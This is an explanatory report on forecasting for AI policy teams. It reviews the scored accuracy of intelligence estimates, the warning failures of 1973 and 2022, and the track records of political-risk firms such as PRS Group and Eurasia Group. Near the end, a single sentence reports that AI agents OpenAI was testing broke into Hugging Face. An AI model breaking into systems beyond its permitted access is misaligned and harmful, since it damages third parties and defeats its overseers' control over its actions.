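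Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether an action causes an outcome. Suppose a system gives a 40% chance of a stricter rule if the developer testifies and 20% if it doesn't. Congress is more likely to call developers when it is already alarmed, so the alarm may explain the whole difference, and refusing to testify might change nothing. One remedy is to add the likely common causes as further conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team, but an AI system could forecast them all for $8,192 at $8 each. Checking the results is harder, because nobody can rerun events with a different choice. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

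AI systems have also been poor at forecasting AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in November. He also rejected two systems' very low odds on a US–China treaty to slow AI, arguing that the question was unlike those they had practised on. He admits that this looks bad, since he urges others to trust such systems. A team should decide in advance which kinds of question it will not leave to AI, because otherwise it will tend to reject the forecasts it dislikes.

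Harford mainly worries that people who buy a forecast miss the thinking that goes into making one. Scenario exercises bring experts and decision-makers together, and Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation. A small team can keep some of that benefit with little effort. Each member writes down a probability and a reason before opening the AI forecast, and the team then spends its meeting on the two or three questions where its probabilities differ most from the AI's. The team should record both sets of probabilities, but it will take a long time to learn which is more accurate. In the spring, Metaculus could not tell from 99 questions whether its professionals or its bots forecast better, and a small team may resolve only 20 or 30 questions in a year.

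## How well intelligence agencies forecast and why warnings fail

A small AI policy team needs years to collect enough resolved questions to judge its own forecasts. Intelligence agencies have made far more forecasts over decades, but they have rarely measured their accuracy. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, a 1969 article for CIA colleagues, Abbot Smith wrote that somebody at his talks always asked how accurate the estimates had been, and that his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing".

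### A Canadian office that kept score

In the 2000s Alan Barnes, of the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, began checking whether the events his office forecast had happened. The psychologist David Mandel recalls in Policy Options that he offered to do the statistics. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011.

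The analysts wrote for senior officials. In their internal drafts they gave each forecast a chance out of ten, but the finished reports didn't include these numbers. One forecast was a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the division later judged what had happened, and agreed on 90% of the 50 cases that both checked.

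94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074, and it splits into variance, discrimination and calibration error like this:

$$0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074$$

Discrimination, the ability to separate events from non-events, accounted for 76% of the variance, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasting. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, scoring 0.951 against 0.909 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

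Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. The analysts were right more often than their probabilities implied, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. This is unusual, because harder questions normally make people overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend each forecast to managers and sceptical officials. Few of their forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so they weren't just hedging.

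Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct afterwards. Mandel and Barnes applied the extremizing formula that the Good Judgment Project had used on its crowd's forecasts, and got the smallest calibration error with $a = 2.2$. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The formula moves every forecast in a group by the same amount, so discrimination stays the same and the Brier score would drop to about 0.060. A simpler version that used only the points on the office's own scale, turning 75% into 90% and 25% into 10%, did almost as well.

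The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose $a$ using the same forecasts they used to measure the gain. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the adjustment. Officials may also have already learned to read this office's 75% as 90%, in which case they would be correcting forecasts that had already been corrected.

### Were the questions easy?

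In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned against comparing the Canadian analysts' scores with those from other studies. The analysts had mostly looked less than a year ahead, whereas the experts in Tetlock's earlier study had forecast anonymously and often looked five or more years ahead. Over half the Canadian forecasts had a squared gap of 0 or 0.01 between forecast and outcome, which suggests that many answers were close to obvious. Outside experts had rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but only after the fact, and Tetlock and Mellers asked what the questions were being compared with. On similar time frames, the best teams in the IARPA tournament had scored about the same as the Canadians.

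The variance of 0.240 is close to the maximum of 0.25, but this doesn't answer the objection, because variance depends on how the questions are worded. For example, 18 of 20 situations might stay as they are while two change. A forecaster who knows nothing about any of them gives each a 10% chance of changing. In the second column below, half the questions are reworded as "Will it stay the same?", and each half includes one of the two changes.

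| | All ask "Will it change?" | Half ask "Will it stay the same?" |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happen | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | **0.09** | **0.09** |

Discrimination now accounts for 64% of the variance, even though the forecaster has learned nothing. The Canadian forecasts included both kinds of statement, so some of the 76% may only reflect knowing that most things don't change in six months.

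The main analysis left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because they had no clear outcome. When Mandel and Barnes gave those cases partial outcomes, the Brier score worsened to 0.090. About 16% of all the forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", and counting each of these as 50% gave a score of 0.097. Both scores are still good.

A larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined whether easy topics explained the good results. It covered 3,622 forecasts, of which it could score 2,013. The forecasts used verbal probabilities, which the researchers translated into numbers. Forecasts between 5% and 95% separated events from non-events better than near-certain ones did, the opposite of what we would expect if the topics were easy. The reports' headline judgments were also as accurate as the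 rest. This weakens the objection that the topics were easy but can't settle it, because nobody gave the same questions to another group. The other 1,609 forecasts were too vague to score, which is a poor result for an office whose readers had to act on them.

### Why most agencies don't track accuracy

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research. They noted that most intelligence organisations still don't track their accuracy, so they don't know whether their analysts are too bold or too timid. The review also found that accuracy falls substantially when readers rely on their own interpretations of verbal probability terms.

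*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) lists objections from US analysts to having their forecasts checked for accuracy. Some said that a warning may lead officials to prevent the event, which makes a good forecast look wrong. Others thought that the purpose of analysis is understanding, or that an early warning is more useful than an accurate one that comes too late.

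The first objection is serious for an agency that warns of a coup its government can stop. It matters much less to an AI developer, whose preparations for a chip rule won't stop the Commerce Department from issuing one. Lehner and colleagues' reply to the general point was that people remember their forecasts as better than they were. In Tetlock's research, experts remembered their probabilities as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what happened than they had been.

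One study showed that forecasts can be scored by inferring probabilities from their wording. Five reviewers read ten published products and estimated the probability that each forecast seemed to imply. Other experts, who hadn't seen those estimates, judged the outcomes of 144 events. Of the 34 events that the wording put at about 80%, 28 (82%) happened. However, only two of the ten products were US National Intelligence Estimates. The others came from the commercial publishers Jane's and Stratfor.

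### American reports against an internal market

A later study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), compared classified reports with a market in which US intelligence staff traded for points. The study posted 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports as questions on the market. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability the reports implied for each forecast. Two or three of them assessed most questions.

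On average, the reports' implied probabilities were 0.416 away from the outcome, compared with 0.302 for the market's. The market had newer information, because its questions were posted at least 13 days after a report came out. But its advantage was smaller when the delay was longer, and it remained when the readers took recent news into account.

The reports were often unclear. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, readers' estimates of the same text differed by 50 points or more.

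Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, argued that it had mostly measured the readers. Each had to give a personal forecast before guessing what the report implied, and the two numbers had a correlation of 0.52. The readers whose own forecasts were better also made the reports look better. Mandel's Brier scores for the same data were:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
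| Internal market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same estimate, allowing for later news | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five people working alone did about as well as the market. They did somewhat better after reading the reports, although that difference could be due to chance. Mandel concluded that the study could neither confirm nor rule out an advantage for the market, and called for a trial that tests analysts and the market on the same questions.

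Some correlation is to be expected because both numbers concern the same event. In the study, readers' estimates of a report correlated on average at 0.43 with their own views and 0.26 with other readers' views. The readers' opinions therefore affected their estimates, but the reports also contained information that different people could recognise. An official who reads "fair chance" has to guess in the same way, so the study may be better evidence of how useful the reports were than of how much the analysts knew.

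The reports' reasoning seems to have been better than their forecasts. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the probability the report implied, and the new estimate was more accurate in 32 of them.

Neither method did better than the base rate. By the counts in Stastny and Lehner's calibration analysis, only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who forecast 18% every time would have scored roughly 0.15, better than the market and level with the best of the readers' forecasts. Nobody could have known that figure in advance, but the probabilities from both the reports and the market were clearly too high overall. Only a third of the events that the reports seemed to rate as about 70% likely occurred.

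### The instinct to expect too much

The same tendency appears in the largest study of national security officials, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). The participants were 1,894 officers and civilians at military colleges that serve more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They made 63,130 judgments, mostly about present facts but some about the future. Statements they thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time.

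The average Brier score was 0.280, so the typical official would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The officials could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but they were so overconfident that this didn't help their scores.

Some participants got a question and others got its opposite, for example whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, or the reverse. The two average probabilities added up to 110% instead of 100%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. A team can easily check its own forecasts for this bias by asking half its members the opposite question.

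Friedman also had some officials spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, almost entirely because they became more cautious.

The way the forecasts were made may explain why the Canadian analysts were too cautious and these officials too bold. The surveys captured officials' quick reactions to 30 or 40 statements on many subjects. The Canadian forecasts came from specialists, and managers and colleagues reviewed them before publication. That suggests review can restrain overconfidence, though it isn't guaranteed to. Friedman cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

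When an AI company's executives discuss Washington in a meeting, they are more like the surveyed officials. Friedman advises such people to treat something that feels likely as nearer 60% than 90%.

### Five, ten and 25 years ahead

For forecasts of up to a year, the horizon seems to matter little. The Canadian forecasts that looked more than six months ahead separated events from non-events about as well as the shorter ones did. Evidence on horizons beyond a year is scarce because researchers have to wait so long to learn the outcomes.

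Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 long-range questions about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, once the last answers came due in 2022. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance. The table compares people's Brier scores with those of a rule that always gives the true base rate for the period, which nobody could have known beforehand.

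| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Borders: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All forecasters were less accurate the further ahead they looked, but how quickly accuracy fell depended on the subject. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error at 25 years was still half that of the base-rate rule. On borders, expertise made no difference, error grew about two and a half times as fast, and forecasters had lost nearly all their advantage over the base rate by 25 years.

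The samples had only four nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions in a calm period.

Even on nuclear weapons, people expected more change over 25 years than occurred, though experts overestimated it less than others did. Yusuf (2009), a Brookings Institution study of proliferation forecasts since the start of the Cold War, likewise found that most were too pessimistic, especially those from outside government.

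AI policy can change quickly, as the reversal on the H20 chip showed, so the 25-year results are little help in forecasting a particular rule.

The study is more useful on how people add up risk over time. If an event has the same chance $f$ each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ years is

$$1 - (1 - f)^T$$

If a region has a 15% chance each year of facing a new chip rule, the chance of at least one over a five-year lease is 56%. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening in the first five years raised that estimate too little for longer periods. An institution can avoid this error by asking for the yearly chance and whether it is likely to rise or fall, then calculating the chance over the longer period itself.

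### A good average and a missed war

In 1997, nuclear experts gave an average 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had happened before 2007, the experts would have averaged 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions and the others 0.73, where lower scores are better.

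An average accuracy score can hide a disastrous miss. Suppose the Canadian analysts had given one war a 10% chance and it had then broken out. The squared error for that forecast would have been 0.81 instead of 0.01, but averaged over 1,514 forecasts, the difference would have raised the Brier score by only 0.0005. The office would still have had an excellent record, even though its government would have been unprepared for the war. Tetlock and Mellers point out that analysts whose only mistake was missing World War III shouldn't expect public praise.

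The Brier score also penalizes extreme misses only slightly more than large ones. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance gets a penalty of 0.81, and one who gave it 1% gets 0.98. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such events, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Under that score, the first forecaster's penalty is 2.3, the second's is 4.6, and the penalty for a forecast of 0% is infinite.

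This is a reason for caution about the recalibration of the Canadian forecasts, which turned every 10% on the office's scale into 0% and every 90% into 100%. That improved accuracy on average, but a minister who hears "no chance" of a war has no reason to prepare for one. An institution can adjust forecasts this way for routine questions and leave them unadjusted for the few events that would wreck its plans.

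### What a warning sign is worth

Rare events also make good warning signs look bad. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month that Commerce will impose chip licences on a new region without notice. A burst of official briefings about smuggling comes before 90% of such rules, and also occurs in 10% of the months when no rule follows. Over 1,000 months, the numbers would be:

| | Rule follows | No rule | Total |
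|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No briefings | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The chance of a rule once the briefings start is 18 out of 116, or about 16%. In Bayes' terms:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 0.16$$

The sign is useful, because it makes the rule about eight times as likely as before. But more than five out of six alarms are false, and someone who acts on every one will soon hear complaints. (Whether 16% justifies acting depends on what a false alarm costs.)

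A second sign of the same quality would raise the probability to 62%, but only if it is independent of the first. Two newspaper stories that rely on the same official are not independent, so they count as one sign.

After a surprise, investigators look at the month in which the rule arrived and find that the briefings already existed. The 98 months in which the same briefings led to nothing are much harder to see, so the investigators conclude that the analysts ignored an obvious warning. The analysts then raise the alarm more readily. Tetlock and Mellers call this the crudest form of organisational learning, because it lowers the threshold for an alarm without improving anyone's ability to tell real threats from false ones.

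For example, a looser definition of "briefings" might catch 98% of rules but also raise a false alarm in 30% of the other months. The chance of a rule after an alarm would then fall to about 6%, and people would have even more reason to ignore it.

### Israel in 1973

On Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies gather at the front. In its assessment the day before, it listed the signs of an Egyptian attack but still judged the probability of war to be low.

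The judgment rested on what Israelis later called "the Concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This described Egyptian policy fairly well for a time, but in the autumn of 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight without those weapons. He did not need to defeat Israel, only to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land under the protection of air-defence missiles, and force the superpowers to arrange negotiations.

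The Concept involved mirror imaging, because the analysts assumed that Sadat, like an Israeli general, would start only a war he could win on the battlefield. It also let them explain away each new piece of evidence. They read the Egyptian build-up as an annual exercise and the Syrian one as a sign that Syria feared an Israeli attack. A dominant concept is most dangerous when it used to be correct, because it has a record of success. A key assumptions check addresses this problem.

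False alarms made later warnings less credible. In spring 1973, warnings of an Egyptian attack led Israel to take costly precautions, including a partial call-up. No attack came, which raised the reputation of Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, who had said war was unlikely. Egypt also held repeated exercises, which made troop movements at the canal seem ordinary. Late on 5 October, a senior Egyptian source told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Israel then mobilised, but only hours before the attack. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

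In the summer of 2026, an AI developer could have had a concept of this kind, namely that the administration didn't want broad chip controls on third countries. That was a reasonable conclusion in May 2025, when the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, but the November 2026 rule showed that it no longer held.

### Ukraine in 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American and British intelligence had detailed knowledge of the Kremlin's plans and warned their allies. The CIA and MI6 were right about the invasion but wrongly assumed that Russia would quickly take over the country. European services refused to believe that the attack would come. This account is from a Guardian article based on interviews with more than 100 insiders, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2026).

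Many European officials could not imagine a full-scale war on their continent in the 21st century, according to NDTV's summary of the same investigation. That assumption was their dominant concept. Mirror imaging also played a part. General Thierry Burkhard, then France's chief of defence staff, said after the invasion that French services had thought conquering Ukraine would be so costly that Russia would choose something else. The war was costly, but they misjudged how Vladimir Putin would weigh that cost.

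Earlier false alarms also gave people reason to doubt the warning. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, traces some of the European distrust to 2003, when the United States and Britain were wrong about Iraqi weapons. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 without invading. But the intelligence behind the new warning was much better than in 2003, and asking how the Americans knew would have been more useful than counting past mistakes.

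The error about Ukraine's defence was just as large. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War*, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien write that expert judgments of the two armies were "wildly at variance with reality", and they were struck by how certain the experts had been. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replied that how wars start, develop and end is inherently hard to predict. That is a fair defence of anyone who said with modest confidence that Kyiv would probably fall, but it does not excuse near certainty. If wars are so hard to predict, the experts should have given a successful Ukrainian defence a much better chance.

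The attack and its outcome needed separate forecasts. Good information about Putin's plans was little help in predicting how well Russian units would fight or whether Ukrainians would resist. Correctly predicting the attack may even have led people to trust the forecast of its outcome more than they should have. The outcome forecast also affects policy, because a government that expects a country to fall in days has little reason to send it weapons that take weeks to arrive.

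A developer that foresaw the November 2026 chip rule would face the same problem. A source in the Commerce Department might know the rule's text and date but not how many licences officials will grant six months later. With the H20 chip, the US government granted licences, but very few sales followed. Forecasters should therefore write one question about whether the rule will come and others about its effects, and look for different evidence for each.

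## What political-risk firms sell and how their forecasts have fared

Companies can't commission a National Intelligence Estimate, so an AI developer that wants outside help predicting the next chip rule usually goes to a political-risk firm. These firms' main products differ in how thoroughly they can be checked.

| Product | What goes in | What the client gets | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
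| Country rating, such as PRS Group's or the Economist Intelligence Unit's | Experts' scores on a fixed list of factors, plus economic data | A number or grade for each country | Only by comparing many ratings with later losses or returns |
| Annual risk list, such as Eurasia Group's | Senior analysts' judgment | Ten ranked threats, with an essay on each | Not without rewriting the entries |
| Retained analyst | A specialist's reading and contacts | Briefings, calls and quick answers | Yes, if the client records dated probabilities |
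| Security advice of the kind Control Risks gives | Incident reports, local staff, site visits | Alerts, travel advice, evacuation plans | Alerts yes, by counting hits and false alarms; plans only in a crisis |

### Country ratings

PRS Group, founded in 1979, publishes one of the best-known ratings, the International Country Risk Guide (ICRG). According to PRS Group's *ICRG Methodology*, its editors score each country on 12 political components worth up to 100 points in total, with more points meaning less risk. Government stability and external conflict are worth up to 12 points each, corruption six and bureaucratic quality four. The editors use their own judgment, guided by preset questions. Financial and economic data are worth up to 50 points each, and a country's overall score is half the sum of the political, financial and economic points. Clients get new ratings for 140 countries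 every month.

A rating like this can barely change in response to the shocks that matter most to an AI developer. The November 2026 chip rule would affect Malaysia's score for "foreign pressures", a four-point part of external conflict that covers trade restrictions and sanctions. If the editors cut that score from four to zero, Malaysia's political rating would fall by four points out of 100 and its overall score by two, while a developer waiting for chips there might have to abandon its whole plan. Clients can change the weights to suit their business, but they have to know beforehand which component will matter.

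PRS also makes best-case and worst-case projections of the ratings one and five years ahead. Nobody can score the range between them unless the firm states how often the outcome should fall inside it, because a very wide range will almost always contain the outcome.

The Economist Intelligence Unit sells a similar service. According to *Country Risk Service*, a page from the reseller Quantec, it includes an overall rating, a political outlook covering war and unrest, and analysis of government finances and foreign debt. Much of that is for people deciding whether a country will repay its loans.

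A separate PRS product, its Country Reports, does contain forecasts that outsiders could score. PRS Group's *PRS Methodology* (2014) explains that specialists name the three most likely governments for each country and give each a probability over 18 months and over five years. They then forecast how each government would change the rules for foreign business. Take an invented country where restrictions on foreign firms' operations are moderate, which counts as 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. The present government has a 60% chance of lasting and would change nothing. A rival coalition, at 25%, would tighten the rules slightly (+0.5), and a nationalist party, at 15%, would tighten them more (+1). The expected change is

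$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 1 = 0.275$$

which takes the score to about 1.3. PRS combines such scores into letter grades from A+ to D- for moving money, investing and exporting. The grades are hard to score, but the 60% is an ordinary probability forecast, and anyone with a few years of back issues could calculate a Brier score for hundreds of them.

Llewellyn Howell wrote in *Evaluating Political Risk Forecasting Models* (2014) that few rating firms deal explicitly with the future, and that few cover the risks to particular industries or companies. He named PRS's two products and a competitor, BERI, as the exceptions on forecasting. Howell was a senior adviser emeritus to PRS, so he had an interest in the comparison.

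### Linking an event to a client

The same event can ruin one firm and help another. A chip rule that strands a developer in Malaysia raises the rents an American data-centre owner can charge. Marino and Rodban, in *Clickbait and Charts to Nowhere*, complain that many political-risk firms ignore this and sell every client the same general analysis.

Good advisers start with an exposure map, which lists the client's assets, purchases, commitments and staff in each place. They then ask which government could disrupt each item and how quickly. The table shows this for a developer that buys American-designed chips and rents space for them in Malaysia.

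| Exposure | Political event | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assets: chips already installed | Washington restricts who may use them remotely | It has to cut off some customers or researchers |
| Suppliers: chips on order | Commerce refuses the licence | It pays for an empty building |
| Contracts: a five-year lease | Any event that stops the chips | Rent continues unless the lease has an exit clause |
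| Staff: engineers on site | Unrest, a visa dispute or an attack | Work stops, and people may need to leave |
| Data: model weights stored there | Washington controls the weights, or Malaysia demands access | It has to move them, perhaps in days |

Most of these dangers come from the US government rather than Malaysia's. Political-risk firms built their tools around the risk that a host country would seize a mine or block profits from leaving. The definition of political risk in *Political Risk and International Valuation* (Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues, 2015) likewise covers only harm that a country's own government, institutions or conflicts do to foreign investments there. A developer that buys only a Malaysian country report is therefore researching the wrong government for most of these dangers.

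The map becomes useful for a budget once each event has a probability and a cost. Bekaert and colleagues recommend putting political risk into a project's expected cash flows. Suppose the Malaysian site saves $10 million a year for five years, the developer discounts future money at 8% a year, and there is a 15% chance each year of a rule that ends the savings for good. The value today is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{5} \frac{10\,(1-0.15)^t}{(1+0.08)^t} \approx 26 \text{ million dollars}$$

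compared with $40 million if the rule never comes. The $14 million difference is the most the developer should pay for full protection, such as insurance or a lease it can leave at any time (leaving aside the cost of moving out in a hurry).

Many companies add the *sovereign spread*, the extra interest a country pays on its dollar bonds compared with the United States, to their discount rate. Bekaert and colleagues found that, on average, less than a third of the variation in these spreads reflects political risk. The rest comes from factors such as global financial conditions and the local economy, so adding the whole spread usually makes foreign projects look too risky. In the Malaysian case, it would probably make the project look too safe. To match a 15% yearly risk, the developer would have to add about 19 percentage points to its 8% rate. Malaysia's spread is far smaller because its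 lenders worry about whether Malaysia will repay them, not about American licences.

### Eurasia Group's 2025 list

Eurasia Group, which Ian Bremmer founded in 1998, is the industry's most visible firm. Every January, Bremmer and the firm's chairman, Cliff Kupchan, publish ten "Top Risks" for the year. The firm's media arm, GZERO Media, later reviews the list publicly, which most competitors don't do. The table summarises GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*, and the last column roughly sorts the verdicts.

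| Entry | GZERO Media's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The G-Zero wins (no country leads the world) | An easy call, though governments avoided conflict | Hit |
| 2. Rule of Don (Trump weakens checks on his power) | Right | Hit |
| 3. US–China breakdown | "Least accurate prediction" | Miss |
| 4. Trumponomics (inflation, slower growth, a stronger dollar) | The dollar fell and the economy did better than forecast | Mixed |
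| 5. Russia still rogue | Another easy call | Hit |
| 6. Iran on the ropes | "Dead on the money" | Hit |
| 7. Beggar thy world (US and Chinese policies hurt other economies) | Less destructive than feared | Mixed |
| 8. AI unbound | Toughest to evaluate, perhaps "a bit early" | Mixed |
| 9. Ungoverned spaces | Worse in some areas, better in others | Mixed |
| 10. Mexican standoff | Underestimated President Sheinbaum's skill with Trump | Mixed |

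Four entries were hits, one was a miss and five were mixed. The success rate is 40% if the mixed entries count as failures and 90% if they count as successes, and there is no set rule for how to count them. GZERO Media itself described two of the four hits as easy calls, so clients learned little from them that they didn't already expect.

The list tends to err toward pessimism. On China, the American economy, world trade and Mexico, events turned out better than it had forecast. We should expect this from a list of threats, because it leaves out disputes that its writers expect governments to settle. Readers should probably discount the severity of every entry a little.

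The US–China entry forecast an unmanaged decoupling of the two economies, led by technology policy. The year began with an alarming trade confrontation, but after China restricted exports of critical minerals, Trump recognised the danger and both sides chose to manage the dispute. The H20 licences that Washington granted in August fit this pattern. A developer that had relied on the entry would have planned for steadily tighter controls on chips for China and been surprised by the reversal.

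Bremmer judged that entry more favorably. In GZERO Media's *Revisiting the top geopolitical risks of 2025* (2025), he wrote that relations broke down sharply, but for far less time than expected. Both descriptions fit the facts, because the original entry never defined a breakdown or its minimum length.

The Iran entry was praised for a more specific forecast, that any Iranian move that alarmed Israel would bring swift American and Israeli strikes. The 12-day war followed in June. GZERO Media noted that the Iranian government had less trouble at home than the entry suggested.

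Eurasia Group's "AI unbound" predicted that most governments would regulate AI lightly and neglect international cooperation, so guardrails would fall behind the technology. GZERO Media, a Eurasia Group affiliate, found this hard to judge because so much AI development happens out of view, but the forecast was mostly about regulation, which governments publish. As evidence that the forecast was early, GZERO cited China's success in getting American chips and the Communist Party's ability to manage disruption from AI, but neither shows that governments regulated strictly. The Commerce Department's decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and Trump's order that agencies challenge state AI laws both support the forecast, so it may have deserved a better mark than GZERO gave it.

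### Earlier lists and the 2026 list

The 2024 list had a similar entry, "Ungoverned AI", which forecast that attempts at regulation would falter. The evidence that year was mixed, as the European Union's AI Act came into force in August but California's governor vetoed a major AI safety bill in September. GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* mentioned neither event and instead discussed AI's effect on politics in Romania, South Korea and Pakistan, and Elon Musk's influence on Trump.

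That review was generous, and the reviewer called none of the ten entries a miss. One entry had warned of financial stress and social unrest from high interest rates. When the worst of this didn't happen, the reviewer praised Bremmer and Kupchan for ranking it only eighth, a way of judging under which no outcome could have counted against the entry.

The Top Risks list for 2020 came out just before the pandemic and didn't include one. GZERO Media's *Reviewing the Top Risks of 2020* argued that Covid-19 mainly worsened risks already on the list, such as a disputed American election and the split between the US and China. That is partly fair, but a client who had prepared for all ten entries would still have had no plan for closed borders and offices. The reviewer named one major miss, a forecast that American policy in Iran, Iraq and Syria would drive up risk in the region. The list also raised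 the possibility of historically low turnout in the American election, but turnout was the highest in more than a century. That mistake was easy to see because turnout is measured.

Eurasia Group (2026) published this year's list on 5 January, and it has a mixed record so far.

- The entry on American power in Latin America discussed the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces had captured him two days earlier, as NDTV's *From Trump And AI To Russia And Water* (2026) recounts, so only the warning about a difficult transition was a forecast.
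- "State capitalism with American characteristics" warned that companies out of favour with Trump could find themselves at a disadvantage, often on national security grounds. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk the next month. This is the list's most useful call for an AI developer, although the appeals court upheld the label, and people will disagree about whether security was a pretext.
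- None of the ten entries was about Iran. Less than two months later the United States and Israel went to war with it. In June, according to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching*, the American and Iranian presidents signed an interim agreement to end the fighting. The list had therefore dropped Iran a year after one of its best forecasts, and it gave clients no warning of the war in which drones hit data centres in the Gulf.
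- The firm listed a further escalation of Trump's trade war as a "red herring", a popular fear it didn't share. In August Trump imposed 50% tariffs on some Canadian goods, including cars, then delayed them by three days as a deal came near. Each side of the argument can claim that one.

In the AI entry of *Top Risks 2026*, "AI eats its users", Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) warned that AI companies under pressure from investors would adopt business models that exploit their users, as social media did. They saw the near-term threat as the decline of human thinking and feeling, not superhuman machines. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The agents weren't superhuman, but a client who relied on the entry would have been watching for a different kind of harm. Bremmer and Kupchan did write in the introduction that the AI boom had almost no governance or alignment, which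 is closer to what went wrong but too general to act on.

### What the reviews lack

The people who grade the lists are not independent. The 2020 reviewer disclosed that Bremmer was their boss, and the 2024 review ended with a note that Willis Sparks had contributed to the lists for 20 years. The reviews do admit mistakes, but an outside judge would have been stricter.

The lists also give no probabilities, and the basis for their ranking is unclear. In *Top Risks 2025* (2025), Eurasia Group defined the list as the political risks "most likely to play out" that year. In 2026 it described the list as the ten biggest threats. A likely but minor risk would rank high under the 2025 definition and low under the 2026 one.

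The wording could improve at little cost. "AI eats its users" forecasts that several of the top AI firms will turn to "extractive business models" and so put society and politics at risk. None of those terms has a fixed meaning. Here is a version that forecasters could score:

> By 31 December 2026, will at least two of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI show adverts inside conversations with their chatbots?

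Under the criteria, a company's announcement, its help pages or a regulator's finding would count as proof. A trial with a limited group of users would qualify, but adverts beside ordinary search results would not. If the forecast included a probability in January, its Brier score could be calculated on the following New Year's Day.

The question leaves out the entry's most interesting claim, that chatbots weaken people's thinking, which nobody could settle in twelve months. A developer might care more about the reaction, for example whether a large state will restrict such adverts by the end of 2027. Eurasia Group could keep its argument and still give clients something to check by printing two or three questions like these under each essay.

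### Testing ratings against losses and returns

Researchers have tested the ratings more thoroughly than the lists. In 1994 Howell and Brad Chaddick compared projections from The Economist, BERI and PRS with the losses that foreign investors later suffered, and PRS did best. In *Asia at risk*, Howell and Xie (1996) tested The Economist's and BERI's models on Asian countries. They found that a model based on a theory of what causes trouble made better forecasts, and that the existing models could be useful after some revision.

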